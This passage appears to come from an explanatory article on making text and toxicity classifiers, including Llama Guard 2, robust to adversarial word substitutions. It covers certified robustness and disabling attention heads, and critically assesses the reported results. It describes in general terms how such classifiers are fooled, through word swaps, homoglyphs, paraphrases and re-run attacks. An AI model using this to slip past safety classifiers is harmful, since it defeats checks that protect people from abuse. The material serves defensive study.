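R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label, and p_B is the share that receive the next most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The radius R is a distance between vectors. The most common label can withstand a larger change when its majority is clearer. With σ equal to 1, a vote of 90 per cent to 10 gives a radius of 1.28, while 60 to 40 gives only 0.25.

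Zhang and colleagues tested Text-CRS with BERT and an LSTM on news stories, Amazon reviews and film reviews. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7 per cent, which is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof covers the change. They didn't test spam or toxicity, and both models are now old.

The guarantee covers only the defined changes, and only within the radius. A proof about word substitutions doesn't cover a homoglyph that turns a word into unfamiliar tokens, or a paraphrase that replaces the whole sentence. The proof also guarantees only that the decision will stay the same, not that the decision is right. If the classifier misses an insult, the proof can guarantee that it will miss the altered versions too. And if a permitted change reverses a sentence's meaning, as deleting "not" can, keeping the same decision may be a mistake.

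### Switching off part of the network

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried to make classifiers more robust without retraining them. A program with access to each classifier's internal calculations replaced words in texts until the classifier's decision changed. The researchers then switched off the attention heads one at a time and measured how many of the altered texts the classifier labelled correctly. BERT and RoBERTa have 144 heads each, and Llama Guard 2 has 1,024.

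RoBERTa gained 70.4 percentage points on altered Wikipedia comments from switching off one head, and Llama Guard 2 gained 37.3 points on altered machine-written statements about minority groups. When the researchers identified heads using half of the altered texts, BERT and RoBERTa did about as well on the other half, so the benefit wasn't limited to the texts used to choose the heads.

The RoBERTa figure, however, mostly reflects harmless comments that were wrongly flagged rather than toxic comments that evaded detection. The program started with 7,400 comments, 583 of them toxic, and changed RoBERTa's decision on 2,415 of the 7,400. At least 1,832 of those must have been harmless comments that RoBERTa flagged after the change. The head that the researchers switched off helps RoBERTa detect toxicity, so without it the classifier flags fewer comments and corrects many of those false positives.

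The same change makes RoBERTa miss more real abuse. It appeared to reduce accuracy only slightly because few of the unaltered test comments were toxic. When half were toxic, switching off that head lowered accuracy from 79.88 to 68.30 per cent. With two heads off, the drop in accuracy ranged from 1.67 points when 10 per cent of the comments were toxic to 36.88 points when 90 per cent were. Furniturewala and Zubiaga didn't measure this drop for Llama Guard 2.

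They also compared switching off two heads with adding altered texts to the training set. The table shows RoBERTa's percentage accuracy.

| Method | Wikipedia comments, unaltered | Wikipedia comments, altered | Machine-written statements, unaltered | Machine-written statements, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5 | 0.0 | 86.2 | 0.0 |
| Two heads off | 93.9 | 73.1 | 85.5 | 29.8 |
| Altered texts added to training | 83.6 | 59.1 | 86.5 | 58.9 |

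Adding altered texts to the training data worked much better on the machine-written statements, where the classifier depended less on any single head, than on the Wikipedia comments. On the comments, it also made RoBERTa worse at classifying unaltered text.

The gains from switching off heads were measured on texts altered to fool the original classifiers, which had every head working. Attackers who knew of the fix could run the same search again with the head switched off, and the gains don't measure how the modified classifiers would do against them.
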